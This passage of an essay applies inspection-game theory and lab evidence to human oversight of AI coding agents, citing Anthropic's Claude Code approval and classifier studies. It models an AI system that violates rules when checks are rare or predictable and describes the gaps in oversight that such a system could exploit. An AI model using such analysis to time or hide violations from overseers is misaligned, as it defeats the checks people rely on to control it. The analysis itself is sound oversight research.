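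The most consistent finding is that few people choose at random, independently of their earlier choices. O'Neill's card players switched too often, while many of Shachat and Swarthout's players, who used computers, repeated themselves. We can therefore expect an overseer's checks to follow a pattern, but we can't predict which one. The harm depends on whether the system's behaviour adapts to that pattern. This is also the easiest failing to fix, since a random-number generator can pick what to check.

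Overseer and system also have to settle on the same equilibrium, and the Oversight Game has more than one. If the agent always plays, overseeing is a wasted cost, and if the human always trusts, asking is. Mutual neglect is therefore stable even at a risky step. In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, an unsafe action cost 50 and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Taking each step separately, the human gains by overseeing only if the agent is likely enough to ask:

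| Chance that the action is unsafe | Overseeing pays if the agent asks more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% of the time |
| 1% | 20% of the time |
| 0.4% | 50% of the time |

People cooperated less in repeated prisoner's dilemmas as this kind of break-even chance rose, so neglect should be more likely when harm is rare. In the minimum-effort game, fixed pairs usually coordinated well, while coordination collapsed in large groups. One person overseeing one agent is therefore a more favourable case than a team in which everyone has to stay alert. The inference is moderately strong, because the incentives match but the laboratory games did not involve AI.

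An overseer who has learned one system's habits may face a different system after an update. Lieberman's players took about a hundred rounds to adjust when their opponent's mix of moves changed without warning, and Gutierrez and colleagues' players scored lowest against the defender that adapted. An overseer would probably keep treating the new version like the old one, and so check it too little if it is worse and too much if it is better. The lag is well supported, but its length in real work is unknown.

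### One prediction, worked through

In the inspection game from the previous section, with its higher penalty, suppose the AI system is the player who may break the rules. The overseer loses 1 by checking, but a check prevents a loss of 5 if the system breaks the rules. The system gains 2 from a violation if nobody checks and loses 8 if someone does. Its payoffs stand for whatever training rewards and penalises, in arbitrary units. In the Nash equilibrium, checks and violations each occur 20% of the time.

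With v and q again the probabilities of a violation and a check, checking beats not checking by 5v − 1, and violating beats complying by 2 − 10q. With a precision of 1 for both sides, the logit rule gives:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(5v − 1))

v = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 10q))

This gives the rates from the previous section, q ≈ 0.40 and v ≈ 0.12. At those rates, the payoff from checking is 0.4 lower than the payoff from not checking, so the overseer checks with probability 1/(1 + e^0.4) ≈ 0.40, twice the Nash equilibrium rate.

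| Precision | Checks | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 19% |
| 1 | 40% | 12% |
| 2 | 30% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| Infinite (Nash) | 20% | 20% |

The extra checking lowers the overseer's losses here because the system breaks the rules less. At a precision of 1, the average loss from checks and missed violations is about 0.76 a round, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium.

The predicted effect has the same direction at every precision in the table, but its size isn't known. The Leipzig estimates imply that inspectors had a precision of about 0.17 per point under the low penalty and 1.4 under the high one. No positive precision fits the Nottingham employers, who inspected most of the time although inspecting earned less. The prediction also depends on the system violating often enough that the overseer continues to expect violations. If the overseer comes to believe that violations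 never happen, checking loses 1, and the predicted checking rate at a precision of 1 is 27%.

### What real overseers do

Programmers who use AI agents already make such choices. Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default until August 2026, when the company began switching its Pro, Max and Team plans to automatic checks. Users could already let it run without asking. Blockchain News, reporting on Anthropic's study of its usage logs, says new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

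This looks like growing trust and a move from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in. But Anthropic cautions, in text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the rise may come from users changing the default setting to suit themselves. The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. Everyone in the comparison signed up after 19 September 2025 and the study came out the following February, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. We also can't tell from the logs whether they interrupted at the right moments.

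Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

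If everyone who read the prompt noticed the danger, these figures are the rates at which people checked, and they are far below what the worked example predicts. For the logit rule to produce a 5% checking rate when a person sees no danger, the cost of reading multiplied by the precision has to be about 3 rather than 1. The laboratory games suggest that people check too often when the equilibrium rate is low, but the testers, who met one bad command in a long run of good ones, hardly checked at all.

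The testers may have been reasonable to skip the prompts. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are and then sees 50 harmless ones should put the chance that the next is dangerous at about 2%. Reading it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous command is more than about 50 times as bad as having to read one. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people may do better on real projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing manual approval with software. It doesn't report whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, so the testers who met it late may have differed from those who met it early.

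Outside the experiment, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most prompts are presumably harmless, and people reject plans for reasons other than safety. Still, people seem to push back more on a few large decisions than on hundreds of small ones, so it is too broad to conclude that overseers stop paying attention.

### What the laboratory leaves out

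Violations were common in the inspection experiments, from 11% of rounds in the most compliant Nottingham treatment to an estimated 69% in Leipzig. If a system does something harmful once in a thousand actions, a person who plays 30 rounds has a 3% chance of encountering even one case. Almost the only experience that learning models could then use as input is that checking was repeatedly a waste of time. Sessions were also short, usually an hour or two, whereas an overseer may do the job all day for months.

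Feedback may matter even more. Nottingham's employers could tell from their payoffs what the employee had done, but an overseer who approves flawed code may hear about it weeks later, or never. An overseer who wrongly believes that violations are common keeps checking and learns that they are not, but one who wrongly believes that they are rare stops checking and never finds out. Over time, missing feedback should therefore push people towards too little oversight, whatever they believed at the start. Tong's operator avoids this only because she sees the outcome of every fetch.

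Most of the subjects were students with no experience of the game. Experts may do better in their own field, as tennis professionals did. The students also played without managers, colleagues, audit rules or legal duties, all of which change the consequences for an overseer who misses a violation.

The laboratory programs waited for the person to move each round, but an AI agent may act faster than its overseer can check. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and its overseer can read 20, the checking rate is at most 2%, whatever the overseer believes or wants. In the worked example, checks at that rate would deter violations only if the penalty were at least 98, instead of 8.

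Some AI systems also may not be players in the sense the inspection game requires. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely. If nobody retrains a system on the violations its overseers catch, the penalty has no effect on its behaviour, and the overseer's task is closer to searching for defects than to playing a game. The inspection results apply best when the system is trained on what the checks find.

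### Rules and software instead of individual judgement

People who run oversight programmes could reply that much of this hardly matters, because a well-run organisation trains its overseers, sets the checking rate and uses a computer to pick the cases. Its overseers don't have to learn the right rate by trial and error.

Game theory supports part of this. In the worked example, suppose the organisation commits to checking 21% of actions and keeps to it. A violation then earns the system 0.79 × 2 − 0.21 × 8 = −0.1 on average, so a system that responds to its payoffs stops breaking the rules. Checking lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.21 a round, about a fifth of what the overseer loses in equilibrium. With a fixed schedule, the overseer doesn't need to form correct beliefs, work out best responses or randomise in their head.

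Its weakness is that someone has to keep paying for checks that look like a waste of money once violations stop. Deterrence also works only if the other side responds to it. The thieves in the Leipzig experiment kept stealing under the high penalty, although theft lost them points on average.

The case for software is even stronger. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

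Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A request that appears only when something looks wrong is more informative than a routine one, which is close to Tong's argument for making requests scarce. The testers saw a dangerous command in a stream of ordinary ones, so their results don't show whether people would read these rarer requests more carefully.

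People also decide whether to use the software and whether to follow its advice. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. When Normann and colleagues let participants override a pricing algorithm, the participants often ignored its advice and earned less than pairs who had handed over control. An organisation that lets its overseers override the software will again depend on their judgement, at least when they reject its advice.
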